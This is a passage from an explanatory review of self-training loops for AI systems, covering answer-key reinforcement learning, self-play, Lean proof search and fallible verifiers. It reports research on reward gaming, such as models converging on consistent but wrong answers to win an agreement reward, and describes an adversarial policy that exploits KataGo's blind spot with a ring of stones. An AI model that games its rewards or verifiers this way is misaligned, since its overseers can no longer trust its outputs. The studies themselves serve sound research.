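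Filtering on final answers ties the reasoning to the truth less closely than it ties the answers, especially when guessing is easy. Suppose a model facing a yes-or-no question reasons soundly 20% of the time, and is always right when it does. The rest of the time its reasoning is irrelevant, and it is right half the time. Of 1,000 attempts, 200 are sound and correct, 400 are unsound but correct, and 400 are unsound and wrong. Checking against the answer key removes the 400 wrong attempts, but two thirds of the remaining 600 have unsound rationales.

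The next rounds depend on what the model learns from this data. If it learns the answer to this question, every later attempt ends correctly, so checking answers against the key no longer removes unsound rationales, and the share of sound reasoning stays at one third. But if the model learns a general way of reasoning and sees new questions in each round, irrelevant reasoning still gives a wrong answer half the time. The odds of sound reasoning then double every round, and its share rises from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and 80%.

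Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that corresponds to the second case in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. If sound reasoning gives the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, training rewards sound reasoning more on average, and its share grows. They acknowledge that this premise can fail when a model's bias happens to produce the right answer. It also fails once the model has learned the answer and gives it after any argument.

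Hints make this problem worse. A model that already knows the answer can end any rationale with it, so unsound rationales pass the answer check about as often as sound ones. Singh and colleagues report that hints substantially increased the number of correct answers with incorrect reasoning in their early experiments. This is a good reason to prefer drawing more samples. But Zelikman and colleagues found that making sampling more random had the same drawback. In arithmetic, the written steps eventually became meaningless and progress stopped. They also describe filtering out bad reasoning on questions with only two options as an open problem.

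### How common flawed reasoning is

Guessing should matter much less when there are many possible answers. If the answers from irrelevant reasoning in the example were random picks from 1,000 numbers, only about one of 800 attempts would be correct, and more than 99% of the accepted rationales would be sound.

Solutions that reach the right answer often contain flawed reasoning, even in mathematics with open-ended answers. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model check such solutions by three other models, and it found unreliable reasoning in 20–40% of them. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counted correct and wrong steps in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. It found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with a correct final answer, and 49.9% were correct in solutions with a wrong one. Training would penalize those correct steps along with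 the mistakes.

Such figures depend on the judge's standards. Ding and colleagues found that many models are too strict and flag harmless details such as an unsimplified fraction.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had human annotators classify the flaws in a four-billion-parameter model's solutions that reached the correct answer. They counted 131 flaws of six types. The most common was ignoring a condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero. Others were more serious, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In 21 cases, which they call "miracle steps", a confused argument suddenly produced the correct result.

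Memorized answers probably explain some of the miracle steps. When the researchers made the model answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. Stronger models also reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 problems chosen because the small model had solved them only that way, the reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The set was deliberately difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems.

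Evidence on whether training removes flawed reasoning is mixed. When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key, accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correctly answered solutions with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. When Wen and colleagues trained the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the share with sound reasoning rose, though slowly. On the easier training questions, the model eventually gave almost only correct answers, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still had flawed reasoning. The same thing happens in the two-option example when a model learns the answers faster than the reasoning.

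Both groups that tried rewarding good reasoning directly got better results. Ding and colleagues penalized flawed solutions, which slowed early progress but led to higher accuracy later. They conclude that flawed solutions help the model learn at first but hold it back later. Mang and colleagues scored each solution against a rubric written for that problem. Their model produced at least one fully sound solution in 1,024 attempts on 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 26.7% when only final answers were rewarded. These methods replace a reliable check of the answer with a less reliable check of the reasoning, so they are also subject to the checking model's errors.

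### Does the training add ability?

A second dispute is whether an answer key helps a model solve new problems or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 questions. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@256 is practically 100%. If training makes it always solve 60 of the questions and never the other 40, both measures become 60%. The trained model is far more useful when it gets one attempt, but it can no longer solve 40 questions that it used to solve occasionally.

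In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given a few attempts at each problem, but worse when given tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The original model could also solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that a trained model could solve. But a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its original at every number of attempts.

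They conclude that current methods don't create new reasoning ability. But these methods can make rare correct answers reliable, which a majority vote usually can't do.

The result isn't universal. Singh and colleagues had found that ReST-EM improved PaLM 2-L at every k they tested. Wen and colleagues argue that pass@k overrates original models because it counts correct answers reached by luck. When they counted only correct answers backed by sound reasoning, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its original on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to 1,024. Training made little difference on two easier benchmarks and brought no improvement on a third, which contains many physics problems.

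But luck doesn't seem to explain everything. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to very hard GSM8K problems and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems the original model had solved, and 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but Yue and colleagues read the solutions themselves, while Wen and colleagues relied mostly on an eight-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. Success at programming is also hard to explain by luck, because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests.

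### The evidence from 2026

Later work suggests that training makes some questions solvable and others unsolvable, and that the losses usually outweigh the gains. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that more questions lost a verified solution than gained one. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked the questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other questions became unsolvable, so the overall score hid the gains.

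They blame the choice of questions. Training typically makes eight attempts per question. If even one succeeds, p is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on that question can't raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the model's range of solutions and hurt its performance on other questions. Late in one run, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

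When Chen and colleagues trained only on questions with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on two difficult benchmarks. These questions would give no signal if wrong attempts were just discarded, but their method penalizes wrong attempts. This lowers the probability of those particular mistakes and leaves more for all other responses, though it doesn't indicate which answer is right.

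Their final method gives the most weight to questions the model rarely or never solves and skips those it solves often. The table shows pass@256.

| Benchmark | Original model | Ordinary training | Focus on unsolved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

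The new method also improved pass@1 on all four benchmarks. This is strong evidence that the losses are avoidable, but weaker evidence that the model gained new ability. The only clear gain over the original model is on AIME 2025, where ten percentage points equal only three problems.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also locates the losses in borderline questions, where a model given few attempts can commit to a wrong answer before it samples the rare correct one. The paper's remedy preserves solutions the original model could already find but doesn't find new ones.

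*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the two sides' explanations are compatible, because a long solution needs many steps to go right. If a problem takes 30 steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about twice in ten million attempts. Practice on shorter problems might raise each step's success rate to 95%, and the whole solution would then succeed 21% of the time. The model would now be able to solve a problem it almost never solved before, even though it had only become more reliable at steps it could already do. GPT-J's progress from short sums to long ones fits this account.

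*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, November 2026) reported a case without the usual losses. As OLMo-2-1B trained, its first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta still consider this sharpening, because the original model could already solve almost all the problems. Simple classifiers that looked for reasoning mistakes in the model's activations did about equally well throughout training, so the model's internal representation of mistakes apparently hadn't become clearer.

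Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so p is rarely exactly zero. If p = 0.001, the model fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and the question looks unsolvable. If training raises p to 0.01, at least one attempt succeeds 92% of the time. One researcher could call this a new ability and another a tenfold sharpening. The experiments by Yue and colleagues, Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't establish how much larger models gain from longer training.

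## Self-play, proof search and self-written problems

An answer key covers only questions that somebody has already written. Some self-training loops avoid this limit by producing their own tasks. A game program can play against itself, and a language model can write problems for another copy of itself to solve. Each loop still needs a way to judge the results, which may be the rules of a game, a proof checker, a running program, a document or just another majority vote.

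### Search as the teacher

The method that inspired STaR comes from board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with stones. It has two parts. A neural network, the apprentice, looks at a position and immediately suggests moves. A tree search, the expert, explores thousands of possible continuations before it chooses. Each round has three steps:

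1. The network plays against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. The search analyzes each position, with the network's suggestions steering it toward promising moves.
3. The network trains to predict how the search divided its attention among the possible moves. It then guides the next round of searches.

The loop works because search usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. In the Hex experiments, a search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one. Doubling the unguided search's simulations raised its win rate only to 56%. The network also learned most of what it could from the search. Playing without search, it won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former tournament champion, when both used 10,000 simulations per move, and it was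 apparently still improving when training stopped.

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind developed independently, applied the same idea to Go with about 100,000 times as much computation. Its successor, AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero as a form of expert iteration. AlphaZero's network also learns to predict the winner from each position, so the search can evaluate a position without playing the game to the end.

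The rules of the game determine who won, so this loop can score an unlimited number of games without error. It also passes the second test for tracking the truth in a broad sense, because if the rules of Hex gave the win to the player who failed to connect, the same untrained network would learn to play very differently.

### The ideal endpoint

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The ideal fixed point is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the minimax value, the best average result they can secure against every possible opponent. A strategy's exploitability is how far its average result falls below this value against its most damaging opponent.

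In rock-paper-scissors, playing each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. A player who chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each is exploitable, because an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 per game.

Self-play doesn't always reach the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if each new version learns only to beat the last one, the loop cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and never settles. Some idealized versions do converge, such as one where each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play.

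Hex and Go have no chance or hidden information, so every position has a definite result under best play. A perfect network would predict all these results correctly, and no amount of search would change its moves. But a network can also stop changing because the search is too shallow to find its mistakes.

Suppose White can win by capturing one of Black's groups, but the network playing both sides rarely considers the necessary moves and finds the capture in only one game out of 100. Black therefore wins 99% of the self-play games from this position, and the network learns to predict that win rate. The prediction is accurate for games between copies of the network, so further training doesn't change it. But Black loses every game against an opponent who knows about the capture.

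### Superhuman programs that lose to a weak player

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play and is much stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program to beat it. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to anticipate replies but had no access to the network's parameters. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

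The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture.

More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games. With 4,096 visits, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games.

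Human amateurs can beat the attacker, so it isn't a stronger Go player in any ordinary sense. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others have since used the attack against several other Go programs.

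Wang and colleagues reason that self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find. This weakness was probably hard to find because both players misjudged rings in the same way. If neither player tries to capture a ring, it survives, and the game's result seems to confirm that it was safe. Search could have exposed the mistake, but it often failed to even with ten million visits, and self-play can't spend an hour on every move.

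The judge here, the rules of Go, scored every game correctly. But it scored only KataGo's games against itself, which apparently contained too few captured rings of stones to correct KataGo's view of them.

### What the defenses achieved

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that used 32 visits. After more training against the new versions, the attacker won again with a slightly different ring.

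Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type of network was responsible for the weakness. The table shows how often newly trained ring attackers won.

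| Defender | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organization FAR.AI, the attacker's 65% win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. But none of the defended programs was safe, and the December 2023 version had a new weakness. An attacker could get it to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games this way when KataGo used 512 visits.

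Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a player who only faces a copy of itself has little reason to explore and can get stuck in a local equilibrium, but their results don't settle the question. The defended programs trained on many games with rings and learned to beat the attackers they had met, but not attackers that used rings of another shape. Missing experience therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the networks also generalized poorly from the experience they had, while human beginners can easily learn the defense. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better, but the experiments did not test it.

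### AlphaProof and the proof checker

A program can check mathematical proofs as reliably as the rules of a game decide the winner. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, has a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses Lean in a loop modeled on AlphaZero. The statement that remains to be proved is like a position in a game, and each proof step is like a move that replaces it with simpler statements. The loop works as follows:

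1. A language model translates mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean.
2. AlphaProof searches for a proof or a disproof of each statement, while a network suggests steps.
3. Lean checks the results. The network trains on the successful proofs, which helps it to find harder ones.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The training set contained 80 million Lean statements (Nature Asia, 2025), which came from about a million problems, so each problem had about 80 versions on average.

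Google DeepMind (2024) tested AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry program, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Together they solved four of the six, matching a silver medalist's performance. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem in the competition. While working on a competition problem, it generated variations of the problem and trained on its proofs of those variations until it could prove the original.

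The checker fixes the main weakness of an answer key, which accepts any argument that happens to end in the right answer. Lean examines every step, so a lucky guess or a confused argument fails. Barring a bug in Lean's small core, the verifier keeps no wrong proofs at all (b = 0). Like an answer key, it can't help with a statement for which the search never finds a proof. (Whether a proof counts as new knowledge, given that it follows from the axioms, is a separate question.)

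### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean guarantees that the formal statement is true, but not that it means the same thing as the original problem. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 1 − 2 equals 0. The claim that (a − b)² + 2ab = a² + b² for all whole numbers a and b is true in ordinary arithmetic. It becomes false if the translator declares a and b to be Lean's natural numbers, because a = 1 and b = 2 then give 4 on the left and 5 on the right.

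A mistranslation can also make a hard problem trivial. If the formal version assumes that a number is both even and an odd prime, any conclusion follows, because no such number exists. Lean would accept the proof, and it would be valid.

DAIR.AI's summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* gives the automatic translator's first-attempt success rate as 60%. The share of faithful translations could be lower among proved statements, because translation mistakes can make statements easier to prove. Suppose 600 of 1,000 translations are faithful and the system proves 60 of them. If many of the other 400 have become trivial and it proves 120, only a third of the proved statements match the original problems. The acceptance ratio of faithful to unfaithful translations is then 0.1/0.3, or one third, even though every proof is correct.

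These errors probably do little harm during training, because the model still learns valid steps from proving an unintended statement or disproving one that became false in translation. But anyone who wants the answer to the original problem needs to know that the translation is right. For the Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand. Someone who relies on a machine-written statement has to read it carefully, though that is usually much easier than checking a long proof.

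### R-Zero: problems labeled by a vote

Outside games and formal proofs, a model that writes its own problems also needs a source of answers. SPIN, an early form of language-model self-play, avoided this difficulty by training each version of the model against its predecessor, with human-written responses as the standard. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that SPIN provably converges to the distribution of its data, so the final model can be only as truthful as the human-written responses.

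Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used no human-written problems or answers in training. Two copies of one language model take the roles of Challenger and Solver. In each round:

1. The Challenger trains to write mathematics problems that the current Solver finds uncertain. If a share s of the Solver's answers agree with the most common one, the Challenger earns 1 − 2|s − 1/2|, minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch.
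2. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The Solver trains on the problems for which between three and seven of the ten answers matched the pseudo-label.

The Challenger receives the full reward when exactly half the answers agree and only 0.2 when 90% do. This keeps the problems difficult but also selects the ones where a vote is least reliable. The labels can still be useful when wrong answers are scattered.

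The Challenger also prevents the loop from settling the way ordinary majority voting does. Once the Solver becomes certain about one type of problem, the Challenger gets no reward for posing it and switches to other types. The Solver therefore keeps training on uncertain labels, however much it improves.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 42.6 on seven mathematics benchmarks before training. Two stronger models judged how many pseudo-labels were correct. The last two columns come from a version in which one model played both roles.

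| Round | Score | Labels right (GPT-4o) | Labels right (Gemini) | Score, one model | Labels right (Gemini), one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. By the third, as many as half of the labels were wrong, and the score fell in the fourth. The two judges' figures differ by up to 14 percentage points, so the exact values are uncertain, but both show a steep decline.

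Wrong labels don't fully explain the collapse. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to get worse when 71% of its labels were still right, while the four-billion-parameter model kept improving until fewer than half were right. Huang and colleagues suggest that a loss of variety or amplification of the model's own biases may also be responsible.

The early improvement also appeared when GPT-4o supplied the answer key. On 200 problems from the first round, the accuracy of single responses rose from 48% before training to 61% after three rounds. It is less clear how much of this gain came from the labels. Training on problems from an untrained Challenger had already raised the benchmark average to 45.0. Random rewards can also improve Qwen models, and R-Zero's gains on two models derived from Llama were smaller, at 2.7 and 2.1 points.

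### Answers from running code

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the vote with a Python interpreter. One model both proposes tasks and solves them. Each task involves a program, an input and its output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the others. For example, it might write a function that reverses a list and removes duplicates, then predict the result for a particular list. Python runs the code to get the reference answer, so that answer is right even if all the model's predictions are wrong.

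A more reliable judge makes harder tasks useful. In Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. A task solved half the time earns 0.5, and one solved one time in eight earns 0.875. R-Zero can't safely favor problems that hard, because an answer with only an eighth of the votes would make a poor label.

The training raised the average mathematics scores of two seven-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points, although all the training tasks were about code. Larger models gained more overall, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for the versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

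Absolute Zero had more accurate labels than R-Zero, but when Huang and colleagues compared them on four models, R-Zero had the higher mathematics average every time. For Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero scored 49.9 and Absolute Zero scored 46.4. R-Zero trained on mathematics problems and Absolute Zero on code, so the subject of the practice problems may have mattered more than the accuracy of the labels, at least over three rounds.

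### Answers from documents

SPICE, a third system from 2025, takes its problems from a large collection of documents. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes its answers as grounded in those documents. A Challenger reads a document and writes a question with an answer that the text supports. The same model, acting as a Reasoner, has to answer it without seeing the document. The average gains were 8.9% in mathematics and 9.8% in general reasoning.

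Unlike a Python interpreter, documents can supply facts about the world that the model doesn't know. If a river had a different length, a good reference work would give a different number, and the loop would train the model toward that number. The loop can track the truth as well as its documents do, provided the Challenger reads them correctly. The model will also learn the documents' errors, and a false claim that appears in many of them would look like a well-supported answer.

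*WIST* retrieves its material from the open web and reports that this typically works better than a fixed collection of documents or self-play with no outside material. The web has broader coverage but also more unreliable text, so higher benchmark scores don't show that every source was reliable.

### Which problems enter the loop

The filter that decides which problems a model trains on may matter more than the judge of its answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested this by having Qwen3-4B-Base write short Python programs and predict their output. The filter admitted a program only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice. Answers were rewarded either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with the model's other answers. The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language where every valid program outputs a single whole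 number. Ranges in the table cover different rewards for the proposer, the role that writes the programs.

| Filter | Reward for answers | Python accuracy | Artificial-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Correctness | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Correctness | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

With the filter on, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correctness, even though the filter never compares the model's answers with the true output. This is probably because wrong answers to a clear problem differ from one another, so agreement favors the correct one.

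Without the filter, the model also trained on programs that crash or have no consistent output, such as those that print a set in arbitrary order. The easiest way to earn the agreement reward was to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps, the model's answers agreed with each other almost perfectly but were almost never correct.

Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward is sufficient without the filter. This holds for their Python experiments, but in the artificial language, rewarding correctness kept accuracy near its starting level even without the filter. The difference makes sense because that language has no programs with ambiguous output, while in Python even a correctness reward is uninformative when a program's output changes from run to run.

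They also report that, without a filter, rewarding the proposer based on true outputs made the agreement-driven solver collapse faster. They suggest that cleaner tasks make it easier for all the answers to agree. The faster collapse may be specific to Python, since the same combination ended at 38% in the artificial language, compared with 18% when the proposer was rewarded based on its own claimed outputs.

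Another set of runs used agreement as the reward and let a fraction of the bad programs through. Accuracy was 67% with no leak and 65% with a 20% leak, but fell to 0.4% with a 40% leak. At that point, a broader average of several tests was still slightly above its starting level, so it would not have revealed the failure. The gap between agreement and correctness on the training problems gave an earlier warning, rising from 0.16 to 0.44 with a leak of only 5%, but measuring it requires the true outputs.

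The results at low leak rates may be less stable than they look. A 5% leak from the start barely reduced accuracy, but with the same leak introduced after 150 steps, accuracy at step 500 was 48% instead of 69%. Either late contamination is much more harmful than early contamination, which would be surprising, or individual runs vary a lot.

### Running out of useful problems

A strict filter prevents collapse but does not keep the loop improving. In Pu and colleagues' experiments with such a filter, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as it reused old problems. It stopped improving after about 440 steps. By the end, fewer than 1% of the programs it proposed were entering the training set. Loosening the filter didn't help, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding problems from outside instead.

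Variety is hard to maintain because a loop can produce new wording without new content. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares the wording of problems within a batch. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that a Challenger can avoid such a penalty by returning to old types of problem in later batches, or by writing different-looking problems that require the same reasoning. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that long conversations between copies of a language model drift toward the same few states whatever the starting topic. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that once a model has learned what its problems can teach, further training acts like self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own output.

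Some newer loops keep improving for more rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026) used no outside data to train models that answer questions about images. An eight-billion-parameter model's reported average accuracy on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and to 56.6% after five. R-Zero had begun to decline by its fourth round, but five rounds are too few to show where MM-Zero's loop ends up. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* instead adds a small number of human-written examples to R-Zero's loop, for the Challenger to imitate and the Solver to train on.

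The longest of these runs, in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), used Lean. One model writes mathematical statements and tries to prove them. Lean rejects false proofs, but it doesn't stop the model from writing pointless or needlessly complicated statements, and earlier versions of this kind of self-play stopped improving for that reason. The new method adds a third role, the Guide, in which the same model scores each statement on how natural it is and how relevant to a set of unsolved target problems.

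With the Guide, the loop needed fewer than 80 rounds to pass the level where the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning would have leveled off. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts per problem. The Guide's scores are the model's own unverified estimates, but a bad score can only waste effort on an unhelpful theorem, not make a false one pass. The target problems come from outside the loop, so they give the scores a fixed reference point.

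## Filtering with a fallible verifier

Lean doesn't accept invalid proofs, but most verifiers make mistakes, and they make some mistakes more often than others. Filtering by people, a classifier or another model can still improve the model being trained for several rounds. Over many rounds, though, the model tends to converge to the outputs the verifier accepts most readily, which aren't necessarily correct.

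### Three answers and one filter

The one-question model used a single acceptance rate for all wrong answers. Real verifiers catch some errors more easily than others, so consider a question with one true answer and two wrong ones:

| Answer | Starting share | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 0.90 |
| Attractive falsehood | 10% | 0.95 |
| Obvious error | 30% | 0.20 |

If training reproduces the mix of accepted answers, each round multiplies the share of each type of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to sum to 1. Of the first 1,000 answers, the verifier keeps 540 true ones, 95 attractive falsehoods and 60 obvious errors, so the share of true answers rises to 540/695, or 78%.

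| Round | Truth | Attractive falsehood | Obvious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 77.7% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| 2 | 82.6% | 15.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 16.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 77.7% | 22.3% | 0.0% |
| 33 | 50.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0.0% |

Accuracy peaks in round 3, and the falsehood becomes more common than the truth just after round 33. Each round multiplies the ratio of truth to falsehood by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so the truth declines relative to the falsehood from the start. Accuracy still rises at first because filtering removes the obvious error.

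The verifier's acceptance rate for correct answers is initially 2.3 times its rate for wrong ones. This ratio falls to 1.04 after two rounds and 0.97 after three, because almost all the remaining wrong answers are then of a kind the verifier tends to accept. Measurements on the original model's answers would therefore overstate how well the verifier filters in later rounds.

The verifier's average accuracy doesn't determine the endpoint either. This verifier gives the right verdict on 78.5% of the starting answers. One that accepts the truth 60% of the time and each wrong answer 50% of the time is right on only 56% of them, but it multiplies the odds of the truth by 1.2 every round, so the loop ends at the truth. In this setup, the endpoint depends only on which answer, among those the model can give, the verifier accepts at the highest rate.

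The training step can change this outcome. If the model adopted the most common accepted answer, as the classifier in Feng and colleagues' theorem does, it would adopt the truth in the first round and never produce the falsehood again. A sampling temperature of 0.8 also favors whichever answer leads early. With it, the truth's lead over the falsehood would grow from 6:1 to 8.9:1 in the first round, instead of shrinking to 5.7:1. The same effect would protect a false answer that led at the start.

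### What curators like best

People filter a model's output when they choose which images to post or which replies to keep. In 2024, Ferbach and colleagues analyzed a loop in which a person picks the best of several outputs and the model retrains on those picks. The model converges to the outputs with the highest reward, which are the ones that person likes best.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends this analysis to curators who disagree. In each round, the model generates K candidates. Each candidate's score combines a common reward with random variation in taste, and its chance of being picked is proportional to its weight, which is e raised to that score. When K is very large, this becomes the rule from the three-answer example, with the average weight in place of the acceptance rate.

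An answer that most people dislike can have the highest average weight. Suppose everyone gives a sober, true answer a score of 1, while a fifth of people give a sensational, false one a 3 and the rest give it a 0. The true answer has the higher average score, 1 against 0.6. But the true answer's average weight is e, about 2.7, while the false answer's is 0.2e³ + 0.8, about 4.8, so the false answer takes over.

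This takeover depends on the assumption that taste varies independently from one candidate to the next, as if a different person scored each. If one person scored all the candidates in a pool, the enthusiasts would control only a fifth of the choices, and by the same arithmetic the loop would settle with the false answer at about 19%.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that a loop without outside data is unstable, meaning that a small change in rewards can lead to a completely different endpoint. In the three-answer example, lowering the falsehood's acceptance rate from 0.95 to 0.89 makes the loop converge to the true answer instead.

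Mixing in data from a fixed source makes the endpoint less sensitive to the starting point. If this reference data makes up more than 1 − 1/K of each round's training data, where K is the number of candidates per choice, the loop has a single stable fixed point and converges to it from any start. With two candidates, that means more than half. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and Zhao and colleagues have a separate convergence result for very large K.

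Much less reference data can be enough to keep the truth ahead permanently, even when those data are no more accurate than the original model. If a tenth of each round's data in the three-answer example keeps the original 60/10/30 mix, the loop settles at 69% truth, 27% attractive falsehood and 4% obvious error.

### A small share of good labels

Adding correct reference data works better still. Let α be the share of each round's data that consists of correct answers from outside, with filtered answers making up the rest. When the truth dominates, the falsehood's share changes by a factor of (1 − α) × 0.95/0.90 per round. If α is above 1 − 0.90/0.95, or about 5.3%, that share shrinks and the loop ends at the truth. Below that threshold, the truth's share settles at 19α, which is 38% when α is 2%.

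The required share is small because the filter removes the obvious errors by itself, so the outside labels only have to offset the gap between 0.90 and 0.95. *Learning from Synthetic Data* studies a setting with no filter, where an ordinary learner could keep a wrong guess forever even when 40% of new labels were independent and correct.

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin et al., 2025) examines how an outside labeler helps a filtered loop. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) points out that this analysis assumes a strong and reliable filter. If the verifier in the example accepted the attractive falsehood twice as often as the truth, more than half of the data would have to come from outside.

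### Convergence to the verifier's estimate

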